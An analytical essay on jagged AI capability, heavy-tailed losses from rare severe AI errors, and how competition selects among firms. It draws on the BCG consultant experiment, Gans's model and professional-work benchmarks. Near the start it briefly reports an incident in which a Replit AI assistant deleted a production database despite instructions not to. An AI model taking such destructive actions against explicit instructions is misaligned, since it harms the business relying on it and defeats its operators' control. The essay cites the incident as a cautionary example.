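# Uneven AI capability, rare severe errors and the selection of firms

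## Average error, spread and rare large losses

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code or images on request. Firms use them to draft contracts, answer customers and write software, and increasingly as agents, which carry out tasks themselves by operating other programs. The systems do well on average on much of this work, but their failures are hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes systems that answer one request correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that differs only slightly in wording or context.

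Most such failures waste a few minutes of somebody's time, but some do far more damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions not to.

Suppose AI-run work is better on average than the work it replaces but occasionally fails badly. Competition among firms rewards low costs, which favors keeping AI-run work, but it also removes firms that run out of money, which a single bad failure can cause. Which effect is stronger depends on how large and how rare the bad failures are, and on who pays for them.

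### Error rate, severity and loss

The error rate is the share of tasks on which the output is wrong, however bad the error. Wang (2026) points out in *ERRORQUAKE*, a test of how badly language models err, that a wrong date and a fabricated court ruling count equally in the error rate.

Severity is how bad an error is, given that one has occurred. Loss is the resulting harm to the firm or other people. The two are only loosely related, because loss also depends on the stakes and on how long the error goes unnoticed. For example, an invented ruling is an equally severe error whether a lawyer deletes it the same afternoon or includes it in a court filing. In the first case, the loss is a few minutes. In the second, the lawyer may face a penalty and the client may lose the case. Severity also has an upper limit of 4 on Wang's scale, whereas a loss in dollars can equal everything the firm owns,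 or exceed it if the loss falls on other people.

The mean loss is the ordinary average across tasks. The variance measures how much losses differ from task to task. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, expresses the same spread in dollars. Because the distances are squared, large losses count heavily, and one loss $100,000 from the mean adds as much to the variance as 10,000 losses that are each $1,000 from it.

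### Two performers with the same average cost

Suppose there are two performers, A and B, each of which could be a person, a team or an AI system. A makes 10 errors per 1,000 tasks, and each costs $1,000. B makes 2 errors per 1,000 tasks, at $500 each, but also makes an error that costs $900,000 once in every 100,000 tasks.

A's errors cost $10,000 per 1,000 tasks. B's small errors cost $1,000 over the same number of tasks, and a 1% chance of a severe error adds $9,000 on average. B's errors therefore also cost $10,000 on average.

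| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | about 0.2% |
| Average cost per 1,000 tasks | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Standard deviation of that cost | about $3,100 | about $90,000 |
| Usual result of a 1,000-task trial | about $10,000 | about $1,000 |

Suppose a manager tries both A and B on 1,000 tasks. There is about a 99% chance (0.99999^1,000) that B makes no severe error, in which case it looks roughly ten times cheaper than A. In the remaining 1% of trials, B looks about ninety times more expensive. A trial of this length is therefore very unlikely to show that the two cost the same on average.

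A longer trial helps, but slowly. After 100,000 tasks there is still a 37% chance that B has made no severe error, and the manager would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The tie depends on the severe error costing $900,000. If it cost $500,000, B would average $6,000 per 1,000 tasks and would be the better choice. At $2 million, B would average $21,000, more than twice A's cost. The better choice therefore depends on the cost of a severe error, but 99 out of 100 short trials would look the same whatever that cost was. The manager would learn a lot from them about B's small errors and next to nothing about the cost of a severe one.

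### Heavy tails

Unlike B's errors, which come in just two sizes, real losses come in every size, so the risk depends on how quickly they become rarer as they grow. Under an exponential curve, the chance of a loss of at least a given size falls by the same factor each time that size rises by a fixed number of dollars, so very large losses almost never happen. A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve.

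The best-known heavy tail is the power law. Write L for the size of a loss. For large x,

P(L ≥ x) ∝ x^(−a)

Under a power law, the chance of a loss of at least x is proportional to x raised to the power −a. The number a is called the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Losses at least ten times as large are a hundred times rarer when a = 2, but only ten times rarer when a = 1. If losses follow the power law from a minimum of $1,000 upward, one in a million reaches $1 million when a = 2, compared with one in a thousand when a = 1.

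The index also decides whether the mean and the variance exist as finite numbers. For a quantity that cannot be negative, the mean equals the area under the curve P(L ≥ x). Far out, that curve behaves like x^(−a), and the area beneath it is finite only if a is greater than 1. The mean of the squared loss, which the variance requires, brings in an extra factor of x. The relevant curve is then x^(1−a), and its area is finite only if a is greater than 2. So at a of 2 or below the variance is infinite, and at 1 or below the mean is infinite too. (Some writers attach the exponent to the density, the curve whose area gives probabilities, instead of to P(L ≥ x). Their exponent is larger by one, and their thresholds are 3 and 2.)

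*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a survey of such distributions in nature and society, explains how an infinite mean appears in practice. Every finite record of losses has a finite average, but that average varies widely from one record to the next, and may be modest many times before it is huge. A firm with losses of this kind can calculate its average correctly every year and still have no guide to the following year's losses.

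A harder objection to answer is that the world contains only so much money, so no loss can be unlimited. Chen and Wang (2024) accept this in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, but reply that infinite-mean models still fit many sets of losses better, and that putting a ceiling on such a model can give varying or even misleading results. That seems right for a single firm. Its capital limits its losses, but its average loss then depends heavily on losses near that limit, which would bankrupt it.

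Such losses occur in ordinary business. Chen and Wang report a study of banks' operational losses, which arise from failed processes, staff or systems. The estimated tail index ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six estimates were below 1, but only two by a statistically significant margin. Chen and Wang also cite indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber risks. These figures don't measure the cost of AI errors, but they come from similar kinds of failure. Until someone measures that cost, we should take seriously the possibility that it has an infinite variance, and perhaps an infinite mean.

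A firm's ordinary errors are a poor guide to its risk of rare large losses. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) notes that a power-law tail restricts only the far end of a distribution. Small losses can follow any pattern, so two firms with identical records of small mistakes can have quite different values of the tail exponent a.

### Unevenness, inconsistency, severity and loss

When people call an AI system unreliable, they may mean that it performs unevenly across tasks, gives inconsistent results between runs, makes severe errors, or loses the firm money. Any of these can occur without the others.

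The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between tasks an AI system does well and tasks it does badly, where tasks on both sides look equally hard to people. An agent might, for example, process every expense claim in dollars correctly and reject every claim in euros. Because it does this every time, the staff notice at once and enter the euro claims by hand. The agent is very uneven, but this causes little trouble. Gans argues that users need to know how a system does on the task at hand, and in this case they can find out in a morning.

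Inconsistency means different results when the same task is repeated. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's customer-service agent that grants three out of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two. Suppose those odds hold for every kind of request, and a clerk reviews each decision before the customer sees it. Then no task is harder for the agent than any other, its errors are easy to reverse, and the firm loses only some of the clerk's time. But inconsistency is harder to work around than unevenness. If an agent always fails on the same 40% of tasks, the firm can find those tasks and send them elsewhere, which it cannot do if the agent fails 40% of the time on every task.

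An extreme case isolates the effect of severity. A legal research program that invents a ruling in answer to every question makes errors about as severe as any in legal research, but it is neither uneven nor inconsistent. A lawyer who looks up every citation before using it loses a little time before cancelling the subscription.

Errors can also differ in severity when the error rate is the same. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, each with 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Their safety score accounts for this difference by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches. But the result is still an average, and A and B would tie on any score that averaged their losses this way. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall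 reliability score because, they argue, averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

The size of a loss can depend much more on the document than on the assistant. Suppose an assistant makes the same small error on every document and every run: it copies each date one day late. In most documents this does no harm, but when the date is the last day for filing an appeal, the client misses the deadline and loses the right to appeal.

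### Selection among firms

Selection changes a population of firms when some kinds fail, shrink or grow more than others, whether or not anyone intends it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that survival depends on actual profits. Firms that make profits stay and firms that make losses disappear, whether the result came from good reasoning or luck. He considered a choice much like the one between A and B, in which one course of action has a higher mean and a wider spread of outcomes than the other. He thought it was nonsensical to ask which one maximizes profit, because each has a range of possible outcomes and only one outcome will happen.

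Suppose 100 firms rely on B, each with $500,000 of capital and 10,000 tasks a year. In the first year, about 90 of them see no severe error and pay around $10,000 for mistakes, while a rival that relies on A pays around $100,000. The other ten or so are ruined, meaning that a loss exhausts their capital and ends them. Each ruined firm can pay only $500,000 of its $900,000 loss, and the rest falls on customers and creditors, so B is cheaper for a firm's owners than for everyone combined. Whether B spreads then depends on whether the survivors' growth and imitation by newcomers outweigh the failure of about a tenth of the firms each year. The survivors' records will look excellent throughout, but Alchian warned that long survival is not evidence against luck unless one knows how many firms started and the size, risk and frequency of the bets they made.

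### Two meanings of reliability

"Reliability" means different things in research on AI agents and research on organizations. Rabanser and colleagues divide agent reliability into four parts. Consistency means that the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, and robustness means that it holds up when the wording of a request or the surrounding software changes. Predictability means that it can tell when it is likely to fail, and safety means that the harm stays within bounds when it does. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman define organizational reliability as low variance in the quality and timing of what an organization delivers, and they argued that selection favors reliable organizations.

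A firm's reliability can differ from its AI agent's. A publisher whose agent writes erratic drafts may still put out a sound magazine every week because its editors fix the drafts. An insurer with a steady agent may still pay claims late because its human reviewers cannot keep up. A firm that relies on B will probably deliver good work on time for years. Customers and investors would reasonably take this for organizational reliability, although nothing limits the harm to a level the firm could survive.

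## Uneven performance on tasks that look alike

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment on management consultants. Researchers from Harvard Business School and several other institutions worked with Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to test how OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available, affected the work of 758 BCG consultants. The team released a working paper that September, and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

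Others soon took up the word "jagged". *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that Gans credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI developer Andrej Karpathy. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, used the phrase "artificial jagged intelligence" in a 2025 interview to describe systems that make dramatic progress but still miscount the letters in "strawberry".

### The consultant experiment

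The researchers had one group of 385 consultants develop a new product and a separate group of 373 solve a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in writing prompts.

The consultants had reason to try hard. An honest effort earned them recognition that counted toward their annual bonus. The bottom 5% lost this recognition, and the top 20% had their performance reported to their supervisors.

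The product group had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. This involved 18 tasks, such as listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Three business students scored each answer from 1 to 10. Consultants with GPT-4 wrote much better answers on average and completed 12.2% more tasks (about 92%, compared with 82% without AI). They also reached the last question 25.1% sooner.

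The business students might simply have liked polished prose, so the researchers had people with experience in footwear design grade the answers again. AI's advantage was slightly larger with these graders. It was smaller, at 12% to 14%, when graders with such experience scored only the creativity of individual shoe ideas.

In the business case, consultants advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with people inside the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given the instructions, the data and the interviews.

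| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: average quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Product tasks: standard deviation of quality | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Business case: correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: coherence of the advice (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Business case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The article's abstract reports that consultants with AI were "19% less likely to produce correct solutions", but the difference was 19 percentage points. About 65% of the consultants with AI chose the right brand, compared with 84.5% of those without it, so those with AI were about 23% less likely to be right in relative terms. Their error rate was more than double, at about 35% compared with 15.5%, and this comparison matters most to a firm because wrong answers cost it money.

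The evidence that training in prompts made things worse is weak. Even if training had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 70.6% and 60% would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence that access to GPT-4 did harm on this case, with or without the training, is much stronger.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Separate graders, including BCG consultants who had not taken part, scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. They were not told which brand was correct. They gave higher scores to consultants who used AI, even among the wrong answers. Wrong answers written without AI averaged 5.3. Dell’Acqua and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 added 1.8 points to a wrong answer, or 1.4 points for consultants who had also had the training.

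That would put a wrong answer written with AI at around 7, while correct answers written without AI averaged 6. A partner who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would therefore tend to prefer the wrong ones. The estimate is rough, since only about 20 of the 105 wrong answers came from consultants without AI. But if it is roughly right, it affects the size of losses as well as their number, because people are slower to question advice that reads well.

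### The spread of quality

The quality of the consultants' product work varied slightly more with GPT-4 than without it, although one might expect using the same model to make their work more similar. The standard deviation was 0.61 or 0.52 with GPT-4, compared with 0.45 without it.

The difference is small, however, and did no harm here. A consultant one standard deviation below the average with GPT-4 alone scored about 5.1, which is higher than the 4.8 of a consultant one standard deviation above the average without AI. The spread hardly changed relative to the average score. Each consultant's score is also an average of up to 18 answers, so the standard deviation measures how much consultants differ from each other, and a consultant who wrote 17 excellent answers and one disastrous one would look unremarkable.

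The spread also casts some doubt on a popular reading of the experiment, that AI is an equalizer, because the standard deviation should have fallen if GPT-4 had strongly evened out the consultants' work. HBS AI Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports gains of 31% for consultants in the bottom half of the baseline task and 11% for those in the top half. But part of that gap would probably have appeared without any AI, because people selected for a low score on one task tend to do better on the next, since some of them were only having a bad day.

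### What one failing task can show

The researchers chose the business case because they wanted a task at which consultants would excel and GPT-4 would struggle. They tested and revised both sets of tasks until each fell on the intended side of the frontier, so the experiment couldn't have found that GPT-4 was good at every task. We also can't draw conclusions from the ratio of 18 successful tasks to one failure, because the researchers chose it.

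Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the task so that consultants could not solve it by pasting the instructions into GPT-4, since that would have shown nothing about the AI's limits. They adapted the case from those BCG uses in job interviews, and a senior partner described the tasks as close to consultants' daily work. They acknowledge that relying on a single task that the AI fails is an inherent limitation, but argue that even one such task can do disproportionate damage when people rely too heavily on the AI.

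This convinces me that such tasks exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. Skilled people with money at stake, working on something close to their normal job, did worse because they had access to a capable AI system. To measure how often this happens, someone would have to draw tasks at random from the firm's work and have consultants do each one with and without AI. If one task in five is like the business case, the firm has a serious problem. The average gain from AI would far exceed the harm if the rate were one in five thousand, unless a wrong answer on that one task were ruinous.

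The claim that the two kinds of work looked equally hard also has limited support. The senior BCG staff who designed the tasks intended them to be of comparable complexity, but no consultant did both kinds, so none could compare them. The product tasks also differed from the business case in that they were mostly open-ended writing, while the case had a single correct answer. The researchers registered their design and main analyses in advance, but the registration did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks.

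The experiment measured how well people did with AI, which is different from the AI's own error rate. GPT-4 got the case wrong when given the materials, but about 65% of the consultants with access to it got the case right, so they must have ignored its conclusion or steered it toward a better one. A firm that gave the case to GPT-4 alone would presumably have done far worse than 65%, and a firm whose consultants distrusted the AI would have done better. The 19-point difference therefore depends on how much BCG's consultants trusted GPT-4 in 2023, a few months after they first encountered it.

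### Other workplaces

Other studies of AI at work also find uneven effects, but often between people. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the best agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

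*Generative AI at Work* reports that the effect also varied with how common a problem was, and that agents gained most on moderately rare ones. A plausible reason is that agents had little practice with these problems, while the assistant still had enough past examples to learn from. If so, the assistant's usefulness doesn't simply fall as problems become rarer, which is another way its strengths differ from a person's.

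In Kenya the pattern among people was the reverse. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI-generated advice improved revenues and profits in a field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs. On average it made no difference, but entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out.

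AI helps the weakest support agents and hurts the weakest entrepreneurs, I suspect because entrepreneurs have to add more judgment of their own. A support agent receives a suggested reply to a particular customer, and the reply either solves the problem or doesn't. An entrepreneur receives several ideas for the business, some good and some bad, and has to pick. The BCG case resembles the Kenyan one because the consultants had to judge whether a plausible recommendation was right.

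The Kenyan result also shows how an average can hide large effects. A lender to such businesses might see no change in their total profits after they all adopted the assistant, even though the weakest borrowers had moved closer to default.

### Professional work in 2026

GPT-4 is several generations old, and the business case might well be easy for a current model. Newer tests of professional work cover many more tasks and measure AI systems working alone.

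OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations, from lawyers and nurses to concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared an AI system's output with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. The best models were approaching the human standard in the original results, and in updated results the best one equaled or beat the professional in roughly 74% of comparisons. That figure doesn't measure how bad the AI's work was when it lost.

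Models also lost for different reasons. GPT-5 was strong on accuracy and calculations and lost mostly on formatting. Anthropic's Claude did especially well on visual quality. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok often left out a requested file or delivered it in the wrong format. A firm that changed suppliers would therefore get a different set of weaknesses, even if the overall score stayed the same.

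The Remote Labor Index gives a much lower estimate of what AI systems can do. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. When the test came out, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026.

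On one broad test of paid work, an AI system matches professionals about three times in four, and on another about one time in six. The kind of work probably matters a good deal to this gap, though the tests also differ in AI models, grading and length of task. GDPval consists mostly of office work, whereas many of the freelance projects require 3D models, video or audio. Someone who had seen only one of these tests would badly misjudge what AI can do for a business.

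The freelance projects also offer the clearest recent evidence of a jagged frontier. The Center for AI Safety found that AI systems' success rate did not fall as projects took people longer, which suggests that what is hard for AI differs from what is hard for people. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

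Some of the failed projects, like the consultants' wrong answers, looked better than the work behind them. Asked to redesign a bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.25%.

The contrast is even starker on simple visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a test that requires looking back at an image repeatedly, for example to count its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 9 of 85 questions right, and Claude Fable 5 got 3, even though Fable 5 had more than twice GPT-5.5's success rate on the difficult freelance projects.

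*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both broad tests of work are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job. The hard part of the BCG case was noticing that a remark in an interview mattered more than the spreadsheet, and tasks carefully specified in advance may contain fewer traps of this kind.

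### The same model with different settings

The boundary can also move when the model and the tasks stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and controls what the model can remember from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

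The difference comes mainly from memory. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations to fit the context window. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, but this explains little of the gap, since the scores at the maximum level in both harnesses were 62.7% and 98.6%.

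An earlier experiment helps explain why memory made such a difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. In long games, it also lost the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted moves with a summary, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

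ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models, because every model gets the same minimal interface. A firm deciding whether to use Astra would care more about its score on the harness the firm intends to use. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, with Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. The fair comparison uses the standard harness for both models, where Astra's 62.7% is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

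How well a business's AI system handles a task therefore depends on its model, memory and tools together. Two insurers could license the same model, and it could handle long claims well at one and badly at the other because the second company's software discards the start of a long file. Neither insurer could learn much about its own system's weaknesses from the other's experience or from a published score.

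### Is unevenness only a mismatch with human expectations?

The frontier may look jagged only because people rank tasks by how hard they are for people. On this view, the jaggedness would disappear if we ranked tasks by how hard they are for AI. A pocket calculator can multiply nine-digit numbers but can't write a sentence, and nobody calls it jagged, because everyone knows what it is for. Dell'Acqua and colleagues come close to this view by defining jaggedness relative to expectations based on human abilities. The freelance projects also support it, because the hours a project takes a person are a poor guide to whether an AI system will succeed.

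I think people's expectations explain why the failures surprise them, but not why the failures happen. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* studies a small neural network trained to predict the next in a series of number boards. A correct prediction depends on a sum of some numbers on the current board and on what happened on earlier boards. While learning to predict, the network also learned to compute this sum, but unevenly, which accounts for part of the unevenness in its predictions. This finding comes from a toy problem, though, and large models may fail for other reasons.

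*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people can recover from mistakes because they monitor themselves, even when they are worse than a machine at each individual step. A student who gets a D on a midterm, for example, can notice the problem and study harder. In the paper's example of a chess endgame, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had tools and feedback but apparently lacked this ability, and better user expectations would not supply it.

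The mismatch view is useful in practice because a firm can work around failures that follow a stable pattern, such as those of the agent that rejects euro claims. This is harder if the outcome depends on small changes of wording, because no list of safe tasks could be detailed enough. The firm would also have to revise the list whenever it changed its model or harness.

### Does progress remove it?

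Newer models do overcome particular weaknesses, sometimes very quickly. On the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) counts low scores from 2025 on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, among the more durable human advantages. Models improved so quickly on the harder ARC-AGI-3 that claims like this need a date. The paper also cites a 12% success rate for robots on real household tasks, a weakness that may last longer.

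However, an agent's results can become more uneven as its average performance improves. Suppose an agent either passes or fails each project, and gets the same result every time it tries that project. If it passes a share p of the projects, the variance of its results across them is p(1 − p), which is greatest when it passes half and zero when it passes all or none. On the Remote Labor Index, the rise in the pass rate from 2.5% to 15.8% increased this variance more than fivefold. An agent that fails nearly every project is useless but predictable. As it improves, a manager has to work out which projects it can do, until its pass rate approaches 100%.

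A new model can also do worse than its predecessor on some tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol using Elo ratings, which express how often one model's work beats another's. Astra scored about 90 points higher on projects that span several weeks and involve thousands of files. It scored about 45 points lower on the company's own version of GDPval, which on the usual Elo scale means that Sol's work would win about 56% of the time. Astra took an average of 24 steps on the GDPval tasks, compared with Sol's 45, but the company did not establish that this caused the lower score.

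A firm that upgraded from Sol to Astra would therefore probably get better results on its longest projects and slightly worse results on some everyday work. If it had spent a year learning which tasks it could safely give to Sol, it would have to recheck some of those tasks with Astra.

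## Why users cannot tell where an AI system will fail

A firm that changes AI models needs some idea of which tasks to recheck. People usually expect a system that does one task well to do similar tasks well too. In Gans's mathematical model, relying on this expectation is risky because the user knows how good an AI system is on average but not how good it is at the task at hand.

### Known points and gaps

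Gans places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number. Along the line, the answers follow a random path called Brownian motion, in which the difference between the answers to two tasks is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the distance between the tasks. Neighboring tasks usually have similar answers, but even a small step along the line can change the answer noticeably.

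The AI has the exact answer at certain points on the line. These points fall at random, independently of each other, with an average of λ points per unit of length. For any other task, the AI draws a straight line between the known answers on either side and reads off a guess, which is the best guess possible under these assumptions. If task x lies between the known points xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁, the variance of the error (its expected square) is

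σ²(x) = (x − xᵢ)(xᵢ₊₁ − x) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)

This is zero at a known point and greatest halfway between two neighboring known points. In a gap of length 4, for example, it is 0.75 one unit from either end and 1 in the middle. In a gap of length X, it is X/4 in the middle and X/6 on average.

A perfect answer is worth 1 to the user, and error reduces this by σ²(x)/q, where σ²(x) is the error variance on task x and q is the user's tolerance for error. If the error variance exceeds q, the user would do better without the AI. A user with a lot at stake, or no easy way to check the answer, has a low q. Someone who can't see σ²(x) has to use the AI for every task or for none, and should use it only if the average error variance is no more than q.

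### Why users encounter long gaps

The average error depends on whether we average over gaps or tasks. The gaps average 1/λ in length, but a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, because long gaps take up more of the line. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

The lengths of the gaps follow the exponential density λe^(−λx). A task's chance of landing in a gap is proportional to the gap's length, so we multiply this density by x, and then by λ to make the total probability 1. The length of the gap around a random task therefore has density λ²xe^(−λx) and mean 2/λ. We can also get this mean by adding the average distances from the task to the nearest known point on each side, which are both 1/λ.

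The average error variance within a gap is a sixth of the gap's length. This variance averages 1/(6λ) across gaps and 1/(3λ), twice as much, across tasks.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 meters and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. If the walker can tolerate an average of only 6 meters, the 5-meter average makes the bridge look acceptable when it isn't.

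A firm could make the same mistake when it buys an AI system. Suppose λ is 1, and a manager tests the system on one task from each gap. The manager will measure an average error variance of about 0.17, but the staff will experience about 0.33. If the firm's tolerance is 0.25, the manager will buy a system that leaves the firm worse off. Gans suggests that this is why staff can become frustrated with a system that did well in evaluations. The firm can avoid this mistake by testing the system on tasks picked at random from its own work, which gives long gaps their proper weight.

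### Adding more known points

Gans represents a better AI system with a higher λ. Doubling λ halves the average gap and therefore the average error variance. In the bridge example, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 meters and the walker's average falls to 3.4 meters. But the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. In the full model, the standard deviation of gap lengths equals their mean for any λ. Gans argues that this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

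But harmful errors can become less common even when relative unevenness stays the same. Suppose the user's tolerance equals the average error variance, so that using the AI for everything just breaks even. Gans's formulas then imply that the error variance exceeds the tolerance on about 38% of tasks. Doubling λ reduces this share to about 12%, and doubling it again reduces it to about 1%. The share falls much faster than the average error variance, provided the user keeps giving the AI the same work.

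Intolerable errors persist if the user gives a better AI riskier work. If λ doubles but the user moves to tasks with half the tolerance for error, the two changes cancel exactly, and the share of intolerable errors returns to 38%. Many firms probably do something like this, since they have little reason to pay for a better system and then use it only for the old tasks.

Unevenness also affects what AI developers choose to improve. Adding a known point in the middle of an 8-meter gap reduces the walker's average error 16 times as much as adding one in the middle of a 2-meter gap, because the benefit grows with the square of the length. A benchmark that gives every gap equal weight would reward both improvements equally, so a developer working toward it has no special reason to fix the worst gaps.

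### The value of seeing local reliability

A user who could see the error variance σ²(x) before each task would use the AI only where that variance was within tolerance. In the break-even case, a user who can't see the variance gains nothing on average. By Gans's formulas, a user who can see it would give the same AI about 62% of tasks and gain about a third of the value of a perfect answer per task, averaged over all tasks.

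Gans finds that knowing where an AI system will fail is most valuable when the system is almost good enough to use for everything. A much worse system does few tasks well enough to use, so users gain little from finding them, and a much better one fails at so few tasks that users gain little from avoiding them.

Real users get less precise information, but it can still help. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports an experiment in which some participants received descriptions of how an AI aid behaved on particular groups of cases. The descriptions significantly improved performance on tasks involving reviews and birds, but not on one involving satellite images. On that task, participants with descriptions started well ahead of those working without AI, but the two groups ended at about the same level.

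Without such descriptions, staff have to learn by trying the system and checking its work. Gans shows that this can be slow if tasks differ in many ways, because staff can infer little from each result about the other tasks. Learning can also stop altogether if staff stop using an AI system for a task it failed at, because they won't find out when a later version can do it.

In this part of the model, Gans assumes that a new version is at least as good as the old one at every task. This assumption makes caution look more wasteful than it is, because a new version can be worse at some tasks, as GPT-6 Astra was.

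### Testing the assumptions

Real tasks differ in more ways than a single line can represent. Gans points out that the inspection paradox still holds with more dimensions, since a random task is still more likely to fall in a large empty region than in a small one. But more dimensions make progress slower. If tasks differ in ten independent ways and the error variance still grows in proportion to distance, doubling the density of known points shortens distances, and reduces the error variance, by only about 7%.

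The assumption that tasks fall evenly along the line is more doubtful. AI developers have the most examples of common requests, so those requests may lie mainly in short gaps. If people took 80% of their steps on the bridge's short spans, they would experience an average of 3.2 meters, which is better than the engineer's 5. The paradox would then matter mostly to firms with unusual work, and a company that answers routine questions might find an AI system better than its test scores suggested.

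The model's errors are also fairly mild. About one task in 2,000 falls in a gap at least ten times the average length, and about one in 23 million falls in one at least twenty times the average. Long gaps become rare so quickly that the error variance has a finite mean and variance, so this kind of unevenness does not by itself produce losses with a power-law tail.

If gap lengths had a power-law tail with index a, the gaps that tasks fall in would have a tail index of a − 1, because a task's chance of landing in a gap grows with the gap's length. The average error variance across tasks would then be infinite if a were 2 or below, even if the average gap were short. Gans mentions in a footnote that gaps might have heavier tails than he assumes, but the paper has no measurements to settle this. Losses could also have a heavy tail when the gaps do not, because a moderate error can cause a large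 loss on an important document.

Gans adds a penalty proportional to the square of σ²(x)/q to represent costly failures. He then compares an AI system with a lower average error to one with a higher average but fewer extreme errors. Users with enough tolerance for error prefer the first, while users with little tolerance prefer the second. A quiz publisher and a heart monitor manufacturer could therefore agree on which system has the lower average error and still sensibly buy different ones.

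### How people generalize from what they have seen

Gans's basic user knows nothing about the AI's reliability on the task at hand. Real users form expectations from seeing the system do other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these expectations in a survey. They asked people how likely an AI system was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked them to reconsider. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task.

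For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. Using a small language model trained on the survey, Vafa and colleagues estimated a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's expectation, compared with 32% for a right answer.

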